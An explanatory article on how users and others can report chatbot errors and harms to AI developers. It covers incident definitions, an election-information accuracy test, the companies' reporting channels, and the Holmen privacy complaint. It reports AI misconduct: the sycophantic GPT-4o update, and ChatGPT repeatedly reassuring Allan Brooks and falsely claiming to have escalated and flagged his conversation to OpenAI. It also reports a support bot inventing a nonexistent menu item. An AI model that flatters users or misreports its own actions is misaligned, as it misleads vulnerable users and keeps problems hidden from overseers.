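# Reporting AI errors and harms to developers, and whether chatbots should report their own

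## What can go wrong in a chatbot's answer, and who is in a position to report it

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions using a language model, a program that builds text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. Some of that text is false, out of date or dangerous to act on. Reporting such an answer means telling someone who can do something about it. That may be the developer (the company that builds and trains the model), the deployer (an organisation that offers a product or service running on someone else's model), a public authority, or a public database that collects AI failures.

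Most of what users send is feedback, such as a rating or comment, which the company collects in bulk without opening a case and usually without replying. An incident report describes one event and opens a case that someone must assess. Aviation and medicine have long used incident reports, but incident reporting for AI is patchy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that even researchers who discover a problem often do not know what to report or where. Since a chatbot is involved in every mistake it makes, this raises the question of whether it could send the report itself.

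### One wrong dose, five terms

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a fever medicine to give a two-year-old, and the answer gives a dose that is far too high and appears on no label. That dose is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The term describes only the text, so it applies whether or not anyone reads the answer.

A flaw is a broader category, covering any behaviour or condition of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or other policy, whether or not it has caused harm. Here the flaw is the model's tendency to invent children's doses, in this conversation and presumably in others. A flaw need not involve a falsehood. For example, a chatbot that gives accurate help with a bomb also has a flaw. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists help in planning explosives attacks among the harms that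 such systems have already contributed to.

Suppose the parent closes the window before reading the answer. Nobody will act on that dose, but the same model is still answering other parents. This is a hazard, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. (Security specialists tend to say "vulnerability" for much the same thing.) If the parent reads the dose, suspects it is too high and checks the package, the event is a near miss, one that could have caused harm but did not. If the parent gives the dose and the child falls ill, it is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to real harm. If the child swallows the dose but by luck stays well, that is also a near miss.

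The chatbot's text is the same in every version of the story. The versions differ in what the parent did next and what happened to the child, and the conversation record may include neither.

People in the field use these terms more loosely than the definitions allow. Longpre and colleagues, for instance, count a real-world policy violation as an incident even if it did no other damage.

### Does an error count if someone catches it?

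The case of the parent who checked the package counts as an incident under one widely used definition but not under another. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in 2020, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, which covers the doubted dose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators follow, requires actual harm in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). The system must have led, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property. Under that definition, the doubted dose could count at most as an "AI hazard", the OECD's term for potential harm. But the doubted dose and the swallowed one come from the same flaw, so an organisation that also collects near misses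 has a chance of learning about the flaw before a child is ill, rather than afterwards, as it would if it collected only incidents in the OECD's sense.

There are decent reasons for the higher bar. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a definition can determine who owes what to whom, and most legal duties to report, which a later section covers, are also triggered by harm. Another reason is volume, because a model that invents a dose for one parent may invent it for thousands, and every separate database entry takes an editor's time. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed that the AI Incident Database file such repeats as "variants" of the first case when they involve the same causes and system and a similar harm. It also proposed a separate category, the "issue", for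 harm that has yet to occur or come to light. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

A database that accepts near misses may still receive few of them. In an early classification of entries in the AI Incident Database, coders marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. According to McGregor and colleagues, most of the database's reports in 2022 came from the popular press. The press is unlikely to cover a near miss such as a parent reading the label in time. Established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

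### How often the answers are wrong: a test on voters' questions

Databases of reported cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many answers went unreported. Measuring one requires putting a fixed set of questions to the chatbots and checking every answer in a sample. Shortly before the US midterm elections, Innovating for the Public Good (2026) gave results from such a test in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to question seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their main questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

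In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, or about two in five of the faulty ones, the mistake could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Accuracy varied more by service than by question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

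NPR, the US public radio network, reported the findings on November 2 in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and asked the companies to respond. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test ran through its API, the interface that software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API responses against its web responses and found them comparable. That check was internal, so an outsider can't easily tell who is right. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions. OpenAI complained of an experiment that "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response". That is a poor description of autocomplete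 questions about deadlines, but a much better one of NPR's own, separate test, in which the reporter pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates and got lists from four of them.

Anthropic also said that requests for advice on who or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one September week. That figure doesn't measure how many people asked about deadlines.

The 13.9% is a rate of wrong answers given to researchers. No voter acted on them, so the test found hallucinations and hazards, as defined above, but did not measure how many incidents such answers cause. It also covers only one subject, in which dates and rules change often and an outdated source does damage, so applying the rate to medicine or law would be a mistake.

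### Who sees what

The researchers could mark an answer wrong because they had something to check it against. In ordinary use, several parties each have only part of the knowledge needed for a report. The example involves all of them if the chatbot also attributes its invented dose to a named paediatrician who never recommended it, and if the conversation takes place in a pharmacy's app that runs on another company's model.

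| Party | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The user (the parent) | The question, the answer, and what happened afterwards | The correct dose; whether other parents got the same figure |
| The person spoken about (the paediatrician) | That the attribution is false | The conversation, which took place on someone else's screen |
| The deployer (the pharmacy) | Its own app, its instructions to the model, and any logs it keeps | How the developer trained the model; the same error in other companies' products |
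| The developer | The model's versions and test results, and the conversations it keeps and may read | What the parent did; much of the setting in which the pharmacy uses the model |
| The model | The text of the current conversation, with any documents or search results in it | Anything that happens after the conversation ends |

Companies can narrow some, but not all, of these gaps with automatic monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The human share may well be higher for wrong answers, because a service that promptly gives a wrong dose is still working technically. Developers and deployers can entirely miss harm spread thinly over many people, and then only those affected can detect it. Longpre and colleagues add that developers and deployers cannot find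 every critical flaw themselves, especially when people use a system in ways that nobody considered during its development.

Much therefore depends on the user, who is badly placed to spot errors because people mostly ask a chatbot what they do not know. A parent who asks for the right dose of a medicine has little to check the answer against. The wording of the answer seldom helps. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news topics, and that many of the biased or inaccurate answers were worded with a confidence that made them more misleading.

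Bot Mutiny reports that in the voting test, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them would notice nothing wrong until they tried to register, perhaps weeks later, and might then blame their own memory or the election office. A voter who happened to register before the real deadline would never learn of the error.

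A user therefore reports a wrong answer only after noticing that something is wrong, connecting it with the chatbot, and taking the time to write. Only a fraction of users complete each step, and these fractions multiply. Suppose 1,000 users receive a false answer, one in ten notices, and one in ten of those writes in. The developer gets ten reports. It would also get ten if only 20 users had received a false answer and half of them had noticed and written in. Few complaints are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

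Reports are also skewed towards failures that users notice at once, such as refusals. Innovating for the Public Good found that 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English. Anyone who got one of these responses knew that something had failed, but a user has no such sign that a deadline in a fluent paragraph is out of date. People about whom a chatbot makes false claims are in the opposite position to the parent. The paediatrician, for example, would recognise the error immediately but hears of it only if someone passes the answer on.

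### Three meanings of "flagging its own errors"

If users miss so much, it is natural to want the chatbot to flag problems itself. This can mean any of three arrangements, which people often confuse.

A chatbot makes an admission when it tells the user that its answer was or may be wrong. For example, a parent might write back that the dose the chatbot gave for their child looks high, and the chatbot might reply that the figure was a mistake and give a lower one. This may protect the child, but it does not in itself send anything to the developer, and the next parent who asks may get the original figure again.

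A self-report is a message the chatbot sends to the developer about its own output. It requires a working channel, which somebody has to build and connect to the model. If the chatbot writes "I have reported this" without such a channel, no report is sent. A chatbot could also send a self-report without admitting the error to the user, so that the developer learns of the bad dose but the parent does not. Unlike an admission, a self-report sends part of a private conversation to a company's staff or systems.

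A separate program reads conversations and marks some of them for review, and the chatbot has no part in that decision. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of screening, in which fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check inputs and outputs during the conversation, slower ones examine more closely whatever the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically go through stored logs. The real-time filters look for harmful or rule-breaking content. A polite reply to a worried parent shows few outward signs of either, so a program would probably have to check the dose itself to catch this error.

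Unless the user supplies the correction, admissions and self-reports both depend on the model recognizing its own error. A later section covers how well models do this. Screening avoids this dependence but needs a second program that is good at spotting the error. Someone must also triage the conversations flagged by self-reports and screening, sorting them by severity and credibility to decide which to examine first. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already place a considerable burden on the people who check them.

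## How a user can report a false or harmful answer today

A parent who has checked the package and knows that a chatbot gave the wrong dose can report the error to the chatbot's developer. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) each offer several ways to do this, but none of the routes open to this parent comes with a promise that a person will reply.

### From the thumbs-down to the bug bounty

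Under the answer, the parent first sees a thumbs-down button, which Google labels "Bad response". On its help page about reporting content, OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to tap the same button, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and to follow the prompts. Completing these steps sends something closer to a report than the feedback given by the first tap alone. But OpenAI offers this route for content that may violate its terms of use or the law, and a wrong dose given in reply to an innocent question arguably violates neither.

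In Gemini, a user who presses "Bad response" can pick a reason, such as "Offensive / Unsafe", and add a comment. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* also describes a "Report a problem" form in the help menu, which accepts a screenshot, and a "Report legal issue" option in the menu below each answer.

Anthropic describes its thumbs-down button in two ways. *Is my data used for model training?* says the button collects feedback, which the company may use for analysis, research and training. *Report a Concern*, a page for Australian users about that country's online safety rules, says pressing it "will begin the reporting process". Both descriptions may be true, but a user who presses the button cannot tell whether doing so has opened a case.

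Users can also report through web forms, which take more effort to find. OpenAI's form accepts reports about conversations, GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) and shared links, which are conversations a user has made visible to others. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report a shared link without signing in, which helps someone like the misquoted paediatrician, who may have no account. Anthropic has one form for shared conversations and another for any output that someone believes breaks its usage policies or local law. The company may stop processing notices from users who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones, according to its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*.

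OpenAI gives one of the few hints about what may happen after a user files a report. Its Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. Filters could fix a wrong dose copied from a bad website, but would do little about one that the model invented.

Anthropic also invites e-mails about safety issues and asks for enough detail for its staff to replicate the problem. In 2025 it listed usersafety@anthropic.com as the address for "erroneous, biased, or even offensive responses from Claude", which is about as close as any of the three companies comes to an address for reporting answers that are simply wrong. Users in the European Union can also write to DSA-users@anthropic.com, according to Anthropic's *Online Safety Contacts*. DSA stands for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.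 The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT faces additional obligations under the same act.

A user who contacts OpenAI's customer support first chats with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if it cannot resolve the issue, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* The page gives no response time. OpenAI asks the user for the steps that led to the problem, the date and time with the time zone, and screenshots. A request with these details is much closer to an incident report than a comment typed under a thumbs-down is, although the page's troubleshooting tips deal with failed uploads and login trouble.

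The last route is the bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding security holes. It mostly excludes cases like the parent's. In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic excludes hallucinations and directs people to an e-mail address instead. OpenAI also excludes them from its policy on security vulnerabilities. Google's AI bounty excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems with content, though SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that the company still encourages researchers to report them.

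In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second bounty, for safety issues that are not security holes, which comes closer to covering the parent's problem. According to OpenAI (2026), the program mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. An attack that hijacks an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". An invented children's dose opens a direct path to harm but probably lacks such remediation steps. Anthropic also runs a model safety bounty, but researchers must apply to join and, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

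OpenAI gave a fair reason for these exclusions in an older version of its bounty rules, where it said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Engineers can patch a security hole, but a tendency to invent doses may have no single cause to repair. This is a good reason not to pay a bounty for every wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why the person who reports one should hear nothing back.

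### What a rating sends along

A thumbs-down on one answer usually sends far more than that answer. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train its models on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out of training. A parent who rates the answer that gave the wrong dose therefore also submits what they said about their own depression earlier in the chat. OpenAI may also train on support chats if the user has left the training setting on.

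Anthropic also stores the entire conversation, but leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copied it into the chat. Google includes personal content that Gemini drew from connected apps. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users who have turned off "Keep Activity", the setting that saves their chats, also send the last 24 hours of their chats as context when they submit feedback. Repeating the question in a new chat and rating the answer there would not keep those other chats out of the report.

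| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options inside the product | Thumbs-down, then "Safety or Legal concern" | Thumbs-down; a "report" button on shared conversations | "Bad response"; "Report a problem"; "Report legal issue" |
| Other routes | Content-report form; support chat | Content-report forms; safety e-mail | Help Center request about personal data |
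| What a rating sends | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, without raw data from connected services | The conversation, with included files and data from connected apps; in some cases the last 24 hours of chats |
| How long the company keeps it | No period given | Up to 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Possible use in training | Yes, even after an opt-out | Yes | Yes |
| Promise of a reply to a rating | None | None | None |

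These periods can continue after the user deletes the chat. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days but keeps data that came with feedback for five years. Google states that deleting a user's activity does not delete chats that human reviewers have seen, or the feedback attached to them.

Anthropic removes the link to the user ID before it uses the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. This protects the parent's privacy, but it also means a reviewer probably can't ask the parent whether the child swallowed the medicine.

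Workplaces face the same trade-off on a larger scale. Anthropic does not train on its business customers' data by default, but a rating creates an exception, according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can switch off the thumbs buttons for everyone, which prevents ratings from making company data available for training but also removes the easiest way to flag a bad answer. In Gemini, users with school accounts can rate an answer but cannot add a comment. A parent using the pharmacy's app may find no rating button unless the pharmacy has built one, and the developer will see those ratings only if the pharmacy passes them on.

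### How a thumbs-down becomes a statistic

Google states that specially trained teams review feedback, so a person may well read some of the comments. Ratings serve a different purpose, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two ways the company has used them. Before a launch, OpenAI runs A/B tests that give a small number of users the new version of a model. It looks at their ratings in aggregate, along with their usage patterns and their preferences between answers shown side by side. It has also used ratings in training.

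That part of training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores the answers using several reward signals, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the simplest form the total score is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is one signal, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer, and each w is the weight the company gives that signal. Training produces many new answers that no user has rated, so developers often use a second model that learns from past ratings to predict whether users would approve.

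Suppose 20 parents receive the invented dose and rate the answer. One has checked the package and presses thumbs-down. The other 19 know nothing about the dose and press thumbs-up because the reply was quick and kind. The approval rate is 95%, so training a model on these ratings would favor answers of this sort. The thumbs-down doesn't open a case, so nobody has to decide whether the dose was right.

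A rating measures how the user felt about the answer. It is good evidence when the answer was rude or useless, but poor evidence when the user cannot check the facts. It is misleading when the answer flatters the user, because people tend to rate flattery highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning eager to please the user at the expense of honesty. OpenAI said the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

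The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially believed that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour more agreeable answers.

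A weighted sum can produce this result without anybody intending it. Suppose a user with a bad business plan could get either a frank reply or a flattering one. In this invented example, the frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the two signals carry equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. With these scores, the flattering reply wins whenever user approval has more than a third of the weight.

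The evidence does not show that the thumbs buttons alone caused the episode. OpenAI wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part" and published no experiment separating their effects. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI emphasized ratings more plainly, conceding that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

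The only warnings OpenAI had before the launch came from its expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more worried about changes in tone and style. The model did well on the standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

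User approval shaped both the model and the decision to release it, so measuring it a second time was unlikely to expose a fault in the first measurement. The outcome might have been different if someone had been required to answer each of the testers' remarks before launch, though it's hard to be sure with a complaint as vague as "slightly off".

After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, the model was clearly misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Aggregate feedback helped somewhat here because it can reveal a sudden change that affects very many users at once, but an invented dose that reaches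 a few parents a week would hardly change the totals.

OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems, including hallucination, block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Before that, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

### What an incident workflow has and feedback lacks

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer comes with none of the five things that a hospital or an IT department normally attaches to a failure report it receives.

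- A case number lets the parent ask later what became of the report, or add that a friend's child was given the same dose.
- A severity grade puts an invented children's dose ahead of an invented film release date.
- A responsible person has to decide what to do about the case, even if the decision is to do nothing.
- A deadline turns silence into a visible failure on the company's side.
- A reply tells the parent whether the company agrees that the answer was wrong, and gives them some reason to report the next one.

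AI companies already provide several of these for security reports. When a researcher reports a security flaw, such as one that lets one user read another's data, Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, tell the researcher once its staff have confirmed the problem, and make its best efforts to keep the researcher updated. The policy sets no deadline for a fix. A parent who reports a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer has no similar assurance of a reply.

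A company could reasonably cite volume as its reason for not opening a case for every thumbs-down. Many people who press it presumably mean only that the answer was too long, and their reports would bury the serious ones. This reason is weaker when people go on to choose "Safety or Legal concern" or fill in a form, because there are likely to be far fewer of them and they have already done a little of the sorting.

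OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may well assign and grade such reports internally, but neither users nor outsiders who want to check whether the company acted can see this. Grading would also need a scale, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification system for AI incidents, so one company could treat a report of a wrong dose as urgent while another leaves it in a general queue.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

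A person about whom a chatbot spreads falsehoods can use data protection law, which does lead to a case. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. These claims were false, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two boys was about the same as between his own sons.

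Holmen discovered the story only because he typed in his own name, and he feared that others might see it too. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes him citing the saying that there is no smoke without fire.

He first complained to OpenAI, which sent what noyb's formal complaint (2025) calls a "template-answer" instead of responding to his request. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna that brings cases on behalf of individuals, filed the complaint for him on March 20, 2025 with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. The complaint relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct errors without delay.

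noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further, so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine without naming a sum. In its view OpenAI's general warning that outputs may be inaccurate was no defence, and amounted to an admission that the product cannot meet the legal standard.

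The law is less settled than the complaint suggests. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that whether a hallucination counts as personal data depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. Holmen's case looks strong on that test because the output gave his full name and mixed the invented crime with true details in the tone of a news report.

A correction is harder to define, because a language model has no entry for Holmen that someone could edit the way a company edits a wrong entry in a customer database. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking stops the chatbot from repeating the falsehood in reply to those prompts, but it also withholds any true information the chatbot might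 have given.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to web search, and by the time of Holmen's complaint it no longer told the murder story when asked about him. noyb accepted that search might make a repetition less likely, but pointed out that the original conversation still existed. It still demanded fine-tuning, presumably because search changes what the model reads before answering but not the model itself.

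The complaint has since moved from Norway to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority. noyb had argued that Norway should handle it because OpenAI makes its decisions in the United States and its Dublin office was probably a formality, opened to benefit from what noyb called the Irish commission's "protection by inaction". noyb's case page shows no update from the commission after June 30, 2025, and still lists the complaint as pending one year and eight months after filing.

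The date-of-birth complaint took a similar path, from Austria to a complaint-handling unit at the Irish commission in January 2025. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the complaint as pending after one year and seven months.

Others in Europe can take the same steps as Holmen, and some companies have made the first one easier. Google lets people ask for the correction of inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers, either with "Report legal issue" under the answer or through a request in its Help Center. The Help Center request doesn't require having the conversation on one's own screen. Anthropic has listed privacy@anthropic.com for correction requests. The misquoted paediatrician could start there, ideally with a link to the conversation or a copy of it, and go to the national data protection authority if the company sends a template reply.

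## When a chatbot says it has filed a report

The easiest way for a user to complain about a chatbot's answer is to type the complaint into the open chat and ask the chatbot to pass it on. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, did this several times in May 2025. ChatGPT assured him that it had alerted OpenAI, but it had no way to do so.

### Allan Brooks and the reports that ChatGPT never sent

Brooks, the founder of a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for e-mails and recipes. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the trouble began when he asked for a simple explanation of pi. The conversation moved on to a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's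 study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that Brooks spent about three weeks and 300 hours on the conversation, which ran to more than a million words. He had no history of mental illness, and he came to believe that the world's technical infrastructure was in imminent danger.

The complaint alleges that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times and that it reassured him every time. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped him write warnings to bodies such as the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. When nobody answered, ChatGPT allegedly told him that a security agency was probably watching him. Brooks then described his discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero.

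He went back and confronted ChatGPT. It defended the theory at first, then conceded that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". This admission did not reach OpenAI, so he asked ChatGPT to alert the company's Trust and Safety team. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation immediately, and later said it had submitted several critical flags. "Prove to me you're self reporting", Brooks wrote. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT said phrases such as "report yourself" automatically set off a critical moderation flag. According to the complaint, it also claimed to have triggered the flag manually.

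Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission and published an analysis in October 2025. He had worked at the company for four years and understood that ChatGPT had no such function. Yet the messages were so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added one since he left. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

ChatGPT's assurances were of several kinds, and each would have needed something different to make it true.

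| What ChatGPT told Brooks | What would make it true | What ChatGPT could know |
|---|---|---|
| It was escalating the conversation to OpenAI | A function that lets the model open a case | That it had no such function available |
| His words had automatically triggered a flag | A screening program that reacts to those words | Nothing, since it cannot see such flags |
| OpenAI's staff would review the session | A person who picks the session for review | Nothing, since this happens outside the conversation |

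Screening might conceivably have flagged the session, but then ChatGPT would have been right only by luck.

### The reports that Brooks sent himself

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team repeatedly, without the chatbot's help. He described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the conversations, so his messages were effectively incident reports. The replies were largely generic. One explained how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. According to Nolan's account of Adler's findings, support staff did not escalate the case to Trust and Safety, the team that ChatGPT said it had alerted.

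His real reports therefore achieved little more than the imaginary ones, so the false assurances were not solely to blame. Such assurances could do more damage with a less persistent user. A parent who reads "I have reported this dose to the developer" has little reason to look for a form. The company then misses a report it would otherwise have received, and has no record that it missed one.

Adler also ran the transcript through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed earlier in 2025 as part of research with MIT and had made public. Landymore reports that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness". Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI could have seen the warning signs by using the company's own tools.

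Those figures are very high, but they come from a conversation already known to have gone wrong. Judging whether the classifiers would have singled Brooks out would also require their scores for ordinary conversations, in which ChatGPT presumably agrees with people and compliments their questions fairly often. Combining the scores with a simpler sign, such as 300 hours of use in three weeks, would probably have left far fewer conversations to check. The classifiers might still have missed the false assurances, since a chatbot can politely claim to have filed a report without flattering the user.

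The complaint cites one of ChatGPT's replies as evidence that OpenAI knew about Brooks's condition, because the reply listed his skipped meals and his calls to security agencies. That inference looks weak, since the list shows only that the details were in the text or stored memories available to the model, not that an employee had read them. Brooks's own messages to support are much better evidence that the company had notice. The case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, according to Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two organisations representing him.

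### Why a model describes functions it does not have

A language model builds its reply from patterns in its training text, which presumably includes many exchanges in which a customer complains and a support agent answers, "I've escalated this." The agent has usually also filled in a form, but the form doesn't appear in the exchange, so a model can learn to write the sentence without learning that a report must also be filed.

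To do more than write, the model needs a tool, a function that the company's software makes available to it. The software describes each tool, such as web search, to the model. To search, the model writes a request in a special format, known as a tool call. The software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, where the model can read them. A reporting tool would work the same way. If the model writes "I am escalating this now" without one, the software only displays that sentence to the user.

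A model's information about its own tools comes from its training and from the company's instructions. Training ends before the product's latest menus exist, and the training text covers many versions of many products. The instructions can be up to date, but they may list only what the model can do. Unless they include a line such as "you cannot contact OpenAI's staff", the model has to infer that limit from the lack of a suitable tool, while replying to a user who is asking it to contact them.

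Screening usually leaves no trace in the text the model receives, so asking the chatbot usually won't reveal whether a conversation has been flagged.

Brooks's distress probably made a false assurance more likely, because a reassuring reply suits an upset person. His conversations took place in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the rollback had evidently not fixed the problem. The transcript itself would also have encouraged more false claims, because once a conversation contains the sentence "I have flagged this", further flags and higher severity levels are natural continuations. When he demanded proof, the chatbot therefore added details that made the story more convincing.

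Brooks's lawyers call the assurances lies, which implies that ChatGPT had the truth available and chose to hide it. The transcript cannot establish that, because a hallucination about the product would read the same.

Chatbots also invent features for other companies' products. Holovaty's *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* describes how ChatGPT told people that Soundslice, a music website that scans images of sheet music, could play guitar notation typed in plain text. Soundslice could not, but people kept uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained the notation. The company took weeks to find out why, and then added the feature.

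### OpenAI's support bot and the missing menu item

A company's support bot can be wrong about the company's own app. In October 2025, a journalist at the technology site ZDNET found that resizing the window of the ChatGPT app on an iPad made the app freeze, and reproduced the fault on a second iPad. According to ZDNET's *OpenAI’s personal assist bot has no thought how ChatGPT works*, the support bot suggested restarting and reinstalling the app, which did not help. It then directed the journalist to a bug-reporting menu item that did not exist. The app's "Report" option was for harmful content in a conversation, such as violence.

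When the journalist pointed this out, the bot agreed. The journalist then emailed OpenAI's support address. The automated replies also recommended the missing menu item, then acknowledged the mistake.

A human spokesperson eventually confirmed that OpenAI had no dedicated channel for consumers to report bugs in the app. The bot's advice probably sounded right because it would have been correct for many other products, including Gemini.

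The error was also fixable. In later tests, the bot said at the start that the app had no bug-report option and asked for a description it could forward to the developers. This is a clear improvement, but a user still cannot tell from inside the chat whether the description reaches anyone.

### Real e-mails to the wrong people

ChatGPT can also help a user send a real report to someone who cannot act on it. In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media described a flood of such messages in *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations* (Koebler, 2026). One came from a man in Russia who had lost his Instagram account, along with 13 years of photos and videos. He had asked ChatGPT whether he could e-mail Meta, Instagram's owner. ChatGPT replied that this was probably impossible and recommended contacting journalists instead. It then gave him Koebler's e-mail address and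 wrote the message in English for him to send.

404 Media received dozens of clearly AI-written tips over several months. When its journalists began asking the senders how they had found the site, all of them named an AI chatbot. One person wrote to 404 Media, the Washington Post, CBS News and several other outlets asking for an "independent investigation" into why a phone had no signal. Another complained that his ChatGPT assistant, "Captain NORBERTA", was unreliable. The assistant had written the e-mail and prepared three attachments, including a press release and a "verified evidence appendix".

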